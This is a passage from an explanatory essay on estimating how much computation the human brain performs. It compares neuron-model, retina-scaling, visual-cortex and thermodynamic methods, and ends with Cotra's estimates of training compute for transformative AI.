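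- no dendrites: 1,000 additions + 10 = 1,010 FLOP
- 10 branches with 100 inputs each: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

A tree can't have more branches of this kind than inputs. Even with 1,000 branches, it would require 12,010 FLOP, about 12 times as many as the simple neuron.

This limit doesn't carry over to a budget that counts FLOP per synaptic event. If each of a neuron's 1,000 inputs spikes once per second, the neuron receives an average of one event per millisecond, which takes one FLOP. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond at 10 FLOP each adds 1,000 FLOP. The branches alone would need 1e17 FLOP/s over 1e11 neurons, about as much as Hodgkin-Huxley. A program that recalculated a branch only when a spike arrived there would add 10 FLOP per event, well within Carlsmith's allowance of 100.

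### A deep network that copies one neuron

A much higher estimate comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), whose work Carlsmith discusses at length. They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex and fed random spikes to its synapses. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the neuron would fire.

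A good match required a network with seven layers and 128 channels, or parallel outputs, per layer. This network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its spike predictions scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Carlsmith estimated the network's cost from its published code, and the lead author told him the result looked about right. The unit is the multiply-accumulate, one multiplication followed by one addition. Per millisecond:

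- first layer: 1,278 synapses × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million
- other six layers: 6 × 128 channels × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 3.4 million

He rounds the total to 10 million per millisecond. At two FLOP each, the network needs 2e10 FLOP/s. Giving each of 1e11 neurons its own copy would take 2e21 FLOP/s. If each synapse receives one spike per second, that is more than 10 million FLOP per synaptic event.

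The complexity seems to come mostly from NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The receptors don't fully explain the large number of FLOP, though. If the smaller network also used 35 steps of input, its hidden layer would still need 5.7 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond, 62% of the larger network's total.

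Nearly all of that first-layer work is multiplication by zero, because at one spike per second a synapse is silent in 999 of every 1,000 steps. A program that skipped the silent steps would cut the first layer from 5.7 million operations to about 5,700, but it would still have to run the other six layers. The larger network would then need about 7e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, nearly two-thirds less than before. Whether the remaining computation is necessary depends on whether modeling a neuron requires the deeper layers.

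There are several reasons to think the brain needs fewer FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper bound and think a much smaller one might work. They also built it to reproduce individual spikes and voltages to the millisecond, a precision the brain's tasks may not require. And a large cortical neuron is a poor model for the cerebellum's granule cells, which make up most of the brain's neurons. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons, at 2e10 FLOP/s each, gives 3e20 FLOP/s.

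Other factors suggest a higher figure. The network copies a computer model rather than a living cell, so it misses anything the model leaves out. It also doesn't learn as a neuron does. And 1,278 synapses is far fewer than the 9,500 per neuron in the human fragment described earlier. With 9,500 inputs, the first layer would need 43 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond, and the whole network would need five times as much compute unless it skipped zeros.

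A network that predicts a neuron can also be far more complicated than anything the neuron computes. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by training a living pyramidal neuron to do something their network can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that the training would work. Carlsmith treats the network result as interesting evidence for a high figure but gives it little weight on its own, because he knew of no similar results when he wrote in 2020.

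### The same work in different units

Even forecasters who agree on a model can report different numbers for it, because they count operations differently.

The smallest of these discrepancies is a factor of two, which arises because some people count a multiply-accumulate as one operation and others count it as two. Carlsmith does both. In his text, he converts 10 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond to 2e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In a summary table, he lists the same 10 million as FLOP and gets a total of 1e21 FLOP/s.

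Papers usually report the compute for neuron models in FLOP per millisecond of simulated time, which makes it easy to confuse an amount with a rate. Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model is the number of FLOP needed to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. A reader who took it for FLOP/s would get 1.2e14 FLOP/s for the brain instead of 1.2e17.

Older estimates often use "operations", "calculations" or "instructions" without saying how they relate to FLOP. In 1996 Robert Freitas counted each synaptic event as one bit and divided the total by 64, because supercomputers used 64-bit numbers. Two years later Bostrom counted each event as five bits and each bit as roughly one operation. Given the same 1e14 events per second, Freitas's method gives 1.6e12 FLOP/s and Bostrom's gives 5e14 operations per second, 320 times as many.

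Estimates given in processor speed must also be converted to FLOP/s. Izhikevich estimated that simulating a brain in real time would take a million processors running at 384 gigahertz, or 3.8e17 clock cycles per second. That equals 3.8e17 FLOP/s only if each processor completes one FLOP per cycle. At 16 FLOP per cycle, the total would be 6e18 FLOP/s. A processor that needs ten instructions to multiply two numbers would complete far less than one FLOP per cycle.

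A chip's advertised speed is a peak that real programs seldom reach. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists a 2026 Nvidia accelerator, the R200, at 5e16 FLOP/s, drawing about 2 kilowatts. For real workloads, the paper assumes 1e12 FLOP per joule to allow for moving data, cooling and idle time. At that efficiency, 2 kilowatts yields 2e15 FLOP/s, a twenty-fifth of the peak. Under the paper's convention of 1e16 FLOP/s per brain, the chip is equivalent to five brains at its peak speed and a fifth of a brain at the realistic one.

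FLOP per joule depends heavily on numerical precision. El Capitan, a supercomputer for scientific work, achieves 5.9e10 FLOP per joule with 64-bit numbers, while the R200's peak is 2.5e13 with 4-bit numbers. A megawatt therefore powers either 5.9e16 or 2.5e19 FLOP/s, although part of the gap is the difference between achieved and peak speed. A forecaster who thinks 8 bits are enough for a synapse should not compare the resulting FLOP estimate with a 64-bit benchmark.

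That peak is also a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A white paper from the chip company Cerebras, cited by Carlsmith, says that 50 to 98% of the multiplications ordinary hardware performs for artificial networks are wasted on zeros. By that estimate, a network that nominally uses 1e10 FLOP per image needs only 2e8 to 5e9. Counting only arriving spikes for the brain but every multiplication for an artificial network therefore overstates the network's needs relative to the brain's.

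These choices can reverse a comparison between brains and chips. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain performs 5e13 to 5e15 FLOP per joule, and concludes that it is far more efficient than current hardware. This estimate comes from dividing the paper's range of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s by 20 watts. With Carlsmith's lowest figure, 1e13 FLOP/s, the brain would perform 5e11 FLOP per joule, half of what *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes for a chip in 2026.

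AI Impacts' communication estimate, mentioned earlier, relies on a test of how fast computers can search a network. The test counts traversed edges per second, where an edge is a link between two points. AI Impacts put the brain at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14, one for each synaptic event. In its eight supercomputers, every trillion FLOP/s of arithmetic speed came with about 1.7 billion traversed edges per second:

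- FLOP per edge: 1e12 / 1.7e9 = 590
- low estimate: 1.8e13 × 590 = 1.1e16 FLOP/s
- high estimate: 6.4e14 × 590 = 3.8e17 FLOP/s

This counts 590 FLOP for each synaptic event, about six times Carlsmith's upper figure, but no one has argued that a synapse needs that much arithmetic. The 590 reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication when they design supercomputers. If they doubled the arithmetic units without changing the wiring, the estimate for the brain would also double.

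Memory and the speed of connections between chips may limit a simulation before FLOP/s does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. At one byte per synapse, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e14 to 1e15 bytes. A V100 holds about 3e10 bytes, so the weights alone would fill 3,000 to 30,000 of them. Together, those chips would have a peak speed of at least 3e17 FLOP/s, which is above the top of Carlsmith's range. Researchers have used large clusters to run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain.

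### What the heat limit allows

Landauer's principle, the basis of Carlsmith's limit method, doesn't depend on any model of a synapse. Erasing a bit reduces the number of states a computer can be in, and the laws of thermodynamics require it to release heat to make up for that. The minimum energy is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. For a brain at 310 K with 20 watts to spend:

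- energy per bit: 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0e-21 joules
- bits erased per second: 20 / 3.0e-21 = about 7e21

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a Landauer limit of 3.48e20 bits per joule at 300 K, or 7e21 bits per second at 20 watts. Carlsmith quotes a higher limit of 1.6e22 bits per second from a 2016 paper by Sandberg, who used 1.3e-21 joules per bit. Sandberg's energy figure is less than half of what Landauer's formula gives at body temperature, so 7e21 is the limit to use.

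Converting bits erased to FLOP requires another assumption. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases at least 8 bits, and real circuits erase more in the intermediate steps. The table shows the highest rate that 20 watts could support under different assumptions, two of which are expressed in molecules of ATP.

| Assumed minimum cost of one FLOP | Highest FLOP/s on 20 watts |
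|---|---|
| 1 bit erased | 7e21 |
| 8 bits erased | 9e20 |
| 512 bits erased, as in an efficient 8-bit digital multiplier | 1e19 |
| 1 ATP molecule | 2e20 |
| 10 ATP molecules | 2e19 |

Under the second row's assumption, the brain could not perform the 2e21 FLOP/s that the deep network copies use. If neurons do something that complicated, they must do it more efficiently than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic would.

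The heat limit isn't a strict cap on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because in principle a computation that keeps enough information to be run backwards doesn't have to erase anything. For example, multiplying two prime numbers loses no information, so recovering them from the product needs no erasure in theory. Yet factoring one such product, of about 800 bits, took researchers some 900 years of processor time at 2.1 gigahertz, or 6e19 clock cycles.

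The better argument is that brain cells don't save energy on this scale. By Lennie's figures, one cortical spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, enough energy to erase nearly 90 billion bits at the theoretical minimum. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith finds such arguments persuasive, but notes that they are about how much energy the brain's parts use and would work almost as well without Landauer's principle.

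### Testing the method on a known chip

Nobody knows the true figure for the brain, but engineers know it for a computer chip. Carlsmith therefore asks what someone who didn't understand a V100 would conclude from counting its parts. It has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives

2e10 × 1e9 = 2e19 FLOP/s

The chip performs about 1e14, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. The investigator counted parts of operations as whole operations. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers needs more than 20,000 transistors, and many other transistors store or route data.

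Simulating a chip from its transistors is just as wasteful. One group simulated the 6502, an early microprocessor that ran at about 1 megahertz, on a computer running at about 1 gigahertz. The simulation reached only 1 kilohertz, so each simulated tick took a million ticks of the newer computer. The true overhead was larger, because a modern processor does much more per tick. By one account that Carlsmith quotes, the newer computer was perhaps two million times faster than the original chip, and the simulation still ran a thousand times slower than that chip, which makes the overhead about two billion.

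Similar savings may be possible when modeling the brain. Local networks of thousands of neurons often behave as though only about ten variables were changing. Some of this duplication may compensate for the unreliability of single neurons, which a digital computer wouldn't need to do. If so, a model could treat whole groups of neurons as units and use far less than 1e13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers this plausible and says it would have been his first priority for further work.

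But it would be wrong to divide every brain estimate by 200,000, because transistors are simple switches, whereas a neuron is a living cell that may do a lot of work between receiving spikes and sending one. Counting the wrong thing can also make an estimate too low. Suppose the investigator could see only the data leaving the V100, about 3e11 bytes per second, and assumed one FLOP per byte. The estimate would be 300 times too low, because the chip does most of its arithmetic without sending data out. Synaptic events are the traffic between neurons, so counting them would also give too low an estimate if neurons do most of their computing internally.

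## From one modelled part to the whole brain

A forecaster who doesn't want to guess how many FLOP a synapse is worth can use the functional method, which scales up from a program that already does the work of one part of the brain:

brain FLOP/s = program's FLOP/s × (size of the brain / size of the part)

The estimate depends on whether size is measured by mass, volume, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use. The formula also assumes that compute grows in exact proportion to size.

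### Moravec's retina estimate

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand it better than almost any other neural circuit, and its job resembles one that robots already did. His calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the million or so fibres that leave the retina for the brain. Each carries news of an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in comparable video, and he took the retina to process about ten images per second:

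1e6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

(An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small beside the others in this section.)

People stop seeing separate images at roughly ten per second. Moravec acknowledged that people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes per second, which would raise the estimate from 1e9 to 5e9. He also left out much of what the retina does. Carlsmith notes that it also anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapts to huge changes in brightness, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected the robot vision figures to be accurate. So 1e9 is a fair estimate for detecting edges and motion, but too low for everything the retina does.

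### How the total went from 1e12 to 1e14

Moravec's estimate for the whole brain rose tenfold twice, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 1e12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up his calculation for the retina by neuron count and got 1e13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14. His retina estimate was 1e9 both times, so the second rise came entirely from switching from neuron count to volume.

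The neuron-count figure is hard to reproduce. Going from 1e9 to 1e13 requires a factor of 10,000, but the brain has about 1e11 neurons and the retina, by his 1998 figure, has 1e8. That ratio is only 1,000, which gives a total of 1e12. To reach 1e13, he would have to count only 1e7 neurons in the retina.

Leaving out the photoreceptors, the cells that detect light, comes close to Moravec's number. According to Carlsmith, they make up most of the retina's 1e8 signalling cells, and the other neurons number in the tens of millions. One reason to exclude them is that a robot vision program starts from an image a camera has already captured. Moravec may also have picked a number between the neuron ratio and the volume ratio, since his 1988 book already mentioned that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

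Moravec also used chess to check his figure of 1e14 instructions per second for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, or 3e12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and counted the match as support for his estimate. But nobody has measured that efficiency. The result would fit a brain figure of 1e13 equally well if the efficiency were about a third, or 1e16 if it were 1/3,000.

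### The size of a retina

The volume estimate depends on the retina's size, for which published figures differ by a factor of more than 20. Moravec puts the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres and about 100,000 times the size of the retina. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and elsewhere as weighing 0.02 grams. Rahul Sarpeshkar uses a retinal area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres.

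| Retina | Area | Thickness | Volume | Brain ÷ retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's dimensions | under 100 mm² | 0.5 mm | under 0.05 cm³ | over 30,000 |
| Moravec's weight, 0.02 g | | | 0.02 cm³ | 75,000 |
| Sarpeshkar's dimensions | 2,500 mm² | 0.16 mm | 0.4 cm³ | 3,750 |

A human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its surface area is about 1,800 square millimetres. The retina lines most of the inside, so Moravec's area is far too small, while Sarpeshkar's is larger than the surface of the whole eyeball. If the retina covers about 1,200 square millimetres, the two thicknesses give volumes of 0.19 and 0.6 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 2,500 to 7,800 times as large. Sarpeshkar's ratio is inside this range and Moravec's are well outside it.

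With a factor of 4,000, Moravec's method gives 4e12 operations per second for the whole brain. That is 25 times lower than his published figure, and lower than the 1e13 he had before he switched to volume. The volume ratio is still higher than the neuron ratio of 1,000, so his reason for switching holds, but most of the increase he got from it came from underestimating the retina's volume.

Carlsmith collects the possible scale-up factors and applies them to Moravec's 1e9 and to two later estimates of the retina's cost, 1e13 and 1e14:

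| Basis | Brain ÷ retina | Brain, if retina is 1e9 | If 1e13 | If 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3–1e5 | 4e12–1e14 | 4e16–1e18 | 4e17–1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3–1e4 | 1e12–1e13 | 1e16–1e17 | 1e17–1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5–1e6 | 1e14–1e15 | 1e18–1e19 | 1e19–1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

The range for mass and volume comes almost entirely from disagreement over the retina's size. The energy factor isn't independent evidence, because Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's power use from its weight, which he put at 0.4 grams. For a retina of 0.02 grams, the same calculation would give a twentieth of the power and raise the factor to 80,000. The synapse factor depends on a count of about 1e9 synapses in the retina, which Carlsmith took from Sarpeshkar but could not trace to its source.

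### Neurons or volume

Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of the whole brain emulation roadmap, objected to the volume ratio in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). He argued that tissues with different structures and constraints can't be compared by volume. The retina has to be flat, which lengthens the distances between its cells, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. The retina is also highly optimised and repetitive. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and put the ratio at 1,000 to 10,000, using 1e11 to 1e12 neurons for the brain.

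Scaling by neuron count with Sandberg's own numbers gives 1e12 to 1e13 (1e9 multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000). Moravec's 1e14 is therefore one or two orders of magnitude too large by this measure, although Sandberg concluded that it might be too small by the same amount.

He also made a separate estimate that did come out higher. He divided the cortex into about 1e8 columns of 100 neurons, linked each column to 1% of the others, and allowed 100 spikes per second on each link:

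1e8 columns × 1e6 links × 100 spikes per second = 1e16 events per second

At one instruction per event, this is 100 times Moravec's figure. But Sandberg rounded down the number of columns. He started with 3e10 cortical cells, which would make 3e8 columns. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, his total would be 9e16 without the rounding.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy. Brains should therefore evolve to do as much useful computing as possible per unit of volume, not per neuron. He granted that the retina might be a special case. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, the retina might compute more per gram than ordinary brain tissue, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina also has to be transparent, which might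 have ruled out better designs and would make his estimate too low.

Neither volume nor neuron count is a very good measure. Much of the brain's volume is white matter, which the retina has little of, and neuron count has the cerebellum problem described earlier. Moravec's argument about cost is an argument for comparing energy use. With realistic figures for the retina, energy and volume both give factors of about 4,000, so this part of the dispute matters less than it seemed to in 1998.

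These ratios leave out some differences between the retina and the brain. Carlsmith notes that the retina probably changes less with experience, and that its circuits have fewer connections and less feedback. These differences don't prove that brain tissue needs more compute per neuron or per gram, and several retina specialists he consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the brain.

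### Newer models of the retina

The compute needed to model the retina is a much larger source of disagreement than the scaling factor. The table's factors run from 1e3 to 1e6, so the choice of measure changes the answer by at most a factor of 1,000. Replacing Moravec's 1e9 with the compute needed for newer retina models raises the answer by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

The newer models are neural networks that predict the activity of ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander cells responding to natural scenes. The correlation between its predictions and the cells' responses was above 0.7, and the cells' own reliability limits this correlation to about 0.8. The network uses about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of activity.

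Most of that computation is in the first layer, which processes the image, and many cells can share that layer. The estimate for the whole retina therefore depends on how many cells one copy of the network can model.

| Ganglion cells sharing the network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e6 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as in a typical experiment | 2e9 | 2e15 |
| 676, the size of the last layer | 3e7 | 3e13 |
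| 2,500, the number of input pixels | 9e6 | 9e12 |

Stephen Baccus, a co-author of the network, could easily imagine scaling it to the larger numbers of cells. Carlsmith uses 2,500 cells, which gives about 1e13 for the retina, but says he has no clear way to choose the number. This choice changes the estimate by a factor of 200, more than the choice between neuron count and volume does.

The 1e14 figure comes from a two-layer network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells. The network captured about 80% of the explainable variation. Carlsmith estimates that it uses about 1e5 FLOP per 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s. He assumed that each of a million ganglion cells would need its own copy. If ten cells could share one, the estimate for the retina would again be 1e13.

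These networks have a harder task than Moravec's programs, because they have to reproduce the cells' activity and not just find edges and movement. But they have learned only a small part of that task. They take black-and-white images of at most 50 by 50 pixels, were trained on a narrow range of scenes, and don't adapt to changes in brightness. A model that handled larger colour images, more varied scenes and changes in brightness might need even more compute.

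Still, 1e13 FLOP/s is probably too high for what the retina does. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, finds edges in colour images of ordinary size and also names the objects. Running it ten times per second takes about 1e10 FLOP/s, half as much as one copy of the salamander network. The retina networks were also designed to predict cells' responses accurately, and nobody has shown that smaller networks would fail.

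Sarpeshkar's estimate for the retina, 1.2e10 FLOP/s, lies between 1e9 and 1e13 and seems more believable than either. It assumes 1e9 synapses, with one multiplication per synapse 12 times per second. Multiplying it by 4,000 gives about 5e13 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats the network-based totals, 1e16 to 1e20, as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than his preferred range of 1e13 to 1e17.

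### An image classifier as a piece of visual cortex

The visual cortex looks more like the rest of the brain than the retina does, and it has a plausible artificial counterpart. Networks trained to classify images develop units that respond to edges and curves, as neurons in the visual cortex do. They also predict the activity of those neurons better than older models. In one study that Carlsmith cites, such a network explained about half of the explainable variation in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. (This area, called V1, is where visual signals first reach the cortex.)

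Carlsmith builds his estimate in four steps:

1. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. It includes the right label in its top five guesses about 95% of the time on a standard test with 1,000 categories, about as often as a careful human.
2. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s.
3. The classifier falls short of human vision in other ways, so he multiplies by a correction of 10, 100 or 1,000.
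4. He divides by the fraction of the brain's capacity that goes to this kind of task. He puts the visual cortex at 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons and assumes that it devotes between 0.3% and 10% of its processing to classifying images.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Share of brain | Correction | Brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 | 1e15–1e16 |
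| High | 0.3% | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16–3e17 |

The range from 1e13 to 3e17 spans a factor of about 30,000. The correction contributes a factor of 100, the share of visual cortex about 30, and the neuron count 10. Of the three, anatomists could measure only the neuron count.

The correction of 10 allows for the human eye's higher resolution. A classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while a million fibres leave each retina. The correction of 100 accounts for the extra compute used by BiT-L, a larger model that is more accurate on photographs unlike those it trained on. Ordinary classifiers' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on a test made of such photographs. Carlsmith says he made up the correction of 1,000. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, including particular ones such as their own mug.

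The share of cortex is even harder to pin down. Carlsmith makes a rough attempt from the monkey recordings. In about half of the V1 neurons, what the monkey saw accounted for about 28% of the variation in activity, and the networks could explain about half of that:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%

But predicting 7% of the activity in V1 doesn't mean doing 7% of its work. In mice, V1 activity is also affected by running and other movements, and by the animal's sense of where it is in a maze. The visual cortex also learns, fills in missing parts of moving images and supports a three-dimensional sense of space. Classification may not be a separate share of its work. Carlsmith compares asking for that share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The question may have no answer, so even a low guess isn't necessarily a safe one.

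The results also depend on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, which locates and names several objects in an image, uses 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as the classifier. Replacing the classifier with EfficientDet-D7, while keeping the same correction and share, would multiply every result by 300. A somewhat larger share would be fair, because EfficientDet-D7 does more of what the visual cortex does, but nobody knows how much larger.

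Newer vision models make the same problem worse. Meta's DINOv3, released in 2025, has a version with about 7 billion parameters that can help with classification, locating objects and judging depth. It divides a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and uses about two FLOP per parameter for each patch:

7e9 parameters × 2 FLOP × 196 patches = 2.7e12 FLOP per image

At ten images per second, that is 2.7e13 FLOP/s, nearly three times Carlsmith's classifier after his largest correction. If the model did the work of 1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 2.7e15 FLOP/s. If it did the work of 0.01%, the whole brain would need 2.7e17. Meta also trained smaller models to imitate the large one. The 300-million-parameter version needs only about 1.2e12 FLOP/s, which would lower both totals by a factor of 23. Progress in vision has therefore not narrowed the estimate, because developers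 can use more compute for a better model or less for one nearly as good.

Estimates based on other tasks tend to be lower. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2019 that a speech recognition system needed 1e9 FLOP/s and did the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives at most 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He got 1e13 FLOP/s from a translation system that used 1e11 FLOP/s and that he equated with 1% of the brain. Ray Kurzweil got 1e14 calculations per second from a program that locates sounds, which used 1e11 calculations per second and which he equated with 0.1% of the brain. Carlsmith had not checked these figures. Like the visual estimates, all three depend on an assumption about what share of the brain's work the system does.

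Carlsmith tentatively takes the visual estimates as weak evidence that his preferred range isn't much too low. Getting well above 1e17 FLOP/s requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about 0.1% of the compute needed to match 1% of V1.

### The hidden exponent of 1

All of these estimates scale up in proportion, which is the same as using a power law with an exponent of 1:

brain FLOP/s = program's FLOP/s × (size of the brain / size of the part)^b, with b = 1

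Nobody has measured b for compute. The rule for exponent errors implies that a small departure of b from 1 changes the whole-brain estimate more when the modelled part is smaller. The table shows the effect on Moravec's factor of 100,000 and on the more realistic factor of 4,000.

| Exponent | Factor of 1e5 becomes | Brain, if retina is 1e9 | Factor of 4,000 becomes | Brain, if retina is 1e9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
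| 0.9 | 32,000 | 3.2e13 | 1,700 | 1.7e12 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1e14 | 4,000 | 4e12 |
| 1.1 | 320,000 | 3.2e14 | 9,200 | 9.2e12 |

An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes Moravec's total by a factor of 3.2, so exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 give estimates ten times apart. With the smaller scaling factor, they are about five times apart. Starting from the visual cortex reduces the error further. If a model does the work of 1% of the brain, the same error in the exponent changes the total by a factor of only 1.6.

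### How visual cortex grows with its input

Exponents far from 1 do occur between connected parts of the brain. Stevens (2001) compared V1 with the lateral geniculate nucleus, or LGN, the relay that passes signals to it from the eyes. The LGN has roughly as many neurons as the retina has output cells. Across 23 species of primate, from tarsiers to humans, he found that the number of neurons in V1 rises as about the 3/2 power of the number in the LGN. With both in millions:

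V1 neurons = 161 × (LGN neurons)^1.5

Tarsiers have 87 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron, and humans have 356. From these ratios, the equation implies that the human LGN has 17 times as many neurons as the tarsier's and that human V1 has 68 times as many. If compute were proportional to neurons, a forecaster who scaled up from tarsier V1 in proportion to the number of LGN neurons would underestimate the compute of human V1 by a factor of four.

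Stevens explains the exponent by what V1 adds to the image. The LGN's neurons are like the pixels of a flat picture, so the sharpness along each side grows as the square root of their number, n. V1 also represents the angle of the lines at each point by which neurons fire. To resolve angle as finely as position, it needs a number of neurons at each point that also grows as √n. The total number of V1 neurons therefore grows as n × √n, or n^1.5. A hundred times as many LGN neurons would make the picture ten times as sharp in each direction and require a thousand times as many neurons in V1.

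The evidence for the number is less direct than the argument. Stevens didn't count V1 neurons in the 23 species. He combined three other relationships:

- V1 volume rises as LGN volume to the power 1.125 (± 0.057)
- LGN neurons rise as LGN volume to the power 0.659 (± 0.06)
- V1 neurons rise as V1 volume to the power 0.902

The exponent is then 1.125 × 0.902 / 0.659 = 1.54. He gives a margin of 0.07, about what the error in the first exponent alone would produce. Including the error in the second exponent raises the margin to about 0.16, if the two errors are independent. Twice that margin gives a range from 1.2 to 1.9, which still excludes 1 but makes 3/2 much less certain.

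The first relationship is close to proportional, so most of the departure from 1 comes from converting volumes to neurons. When the LGN's volume grows tenfold, its neuron count grows only 4.6-fold. The two brain parts therefore grow almost proportionally when measured by volume, but far from proportionally when measured by neuron count, which is another reason Sandberg's and Moravec's measures aren't interchangeable.

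The last relationship assumes that every square millimetre of V1 has the same number of neurons beneath it in every primate. Later direct cell counts cast doubt on such conversions, because neuron density varies within V1 and by a factor of five to eight across the cortex of a single primate. *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?* also warns that a larger cortical area may have bigger cells instead of more of them.

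Neuron counts in apes partly test Stevens's law. His equation implies that human V1 has about 1.7 billion neurons. A 1995 estimate was only 280 million, or about 40 for each LGN neuron. The tarsier has 87 for each LGN neuron, so this estimate would make humans a clear exception to the law. But Carlsmith thinks it may be ten times too low, because two later studies found about 0.7 and 1.5 billion neurons in the V1 of chimpanzees, whose brains are much smaller than ours. Those counts fit the law better, although they differ by a factor of two.

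V1's share of cortical neurons also varies among primates. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, V1 has about a third of all cortical neurons in non-human primates. In humans, 1.7 billion neurons in V1 would be about a tenth of the cortical total. A forecaster who used the non-human primate share to scale up a model of V1 would underestimate the human cortex by a factor of three.

However, Stevens's exponent shouldn't be used to scale from the retina to the whole brain, because it describes how one part grows relative to another across species, whereas Moravec compared two parts of a single brain. Stevens found a similar slope between the volumes of the whole thalamus, which contains the LGN, and the whole neocortex, and suggested that other cortical areas might follow the same principle. If the 3/2 power did apply to Moravec's factor of 100,000, his total would rise from 1e14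 to 3e16. Applying it this way is speculative, but proportional growth is also an assumption.

Researchers can't determine the exponent from a single modelled part. With Moravec's factor of 100,000, an exponent of 0.9 gives the same total as an exponent of 1 combined with brain tissue that does about a third as much computing per gram as the retina. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need working models of several parts of different sizes, and would have to know how much of each part's work its model did.

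## From a brain-sized model to the compute needed to train it

The estimates so far are of run-time compute, but a forecast also needs training compute. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates the compute needed to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. Her median estimates range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP, depending on the method.

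### Counting a lifetime

The simplest estimate multiplies the brain's compute per second by the time a person takes to grow up and learn. Cotra's figures of 1e15 FLOP/s and a billion seconds (about 32 years) give the 1e24 FLOP worked out earlier. That is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra thinks the figure is much too low, because AI systems need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She also cites a brief comparison by Paul Christiano of human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in what it takes to make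 them, and training a model is more like making an invention than running it. She therefore raises the estimate a thousandfold, to 1e27 FLOP, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary.

Even this higher figure implied a good chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Since no company had, Cotra cut off the lowest values, which raised the median to 1e28, and gave the route a weight of only 5%.

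### Parameters, data points and horizon length

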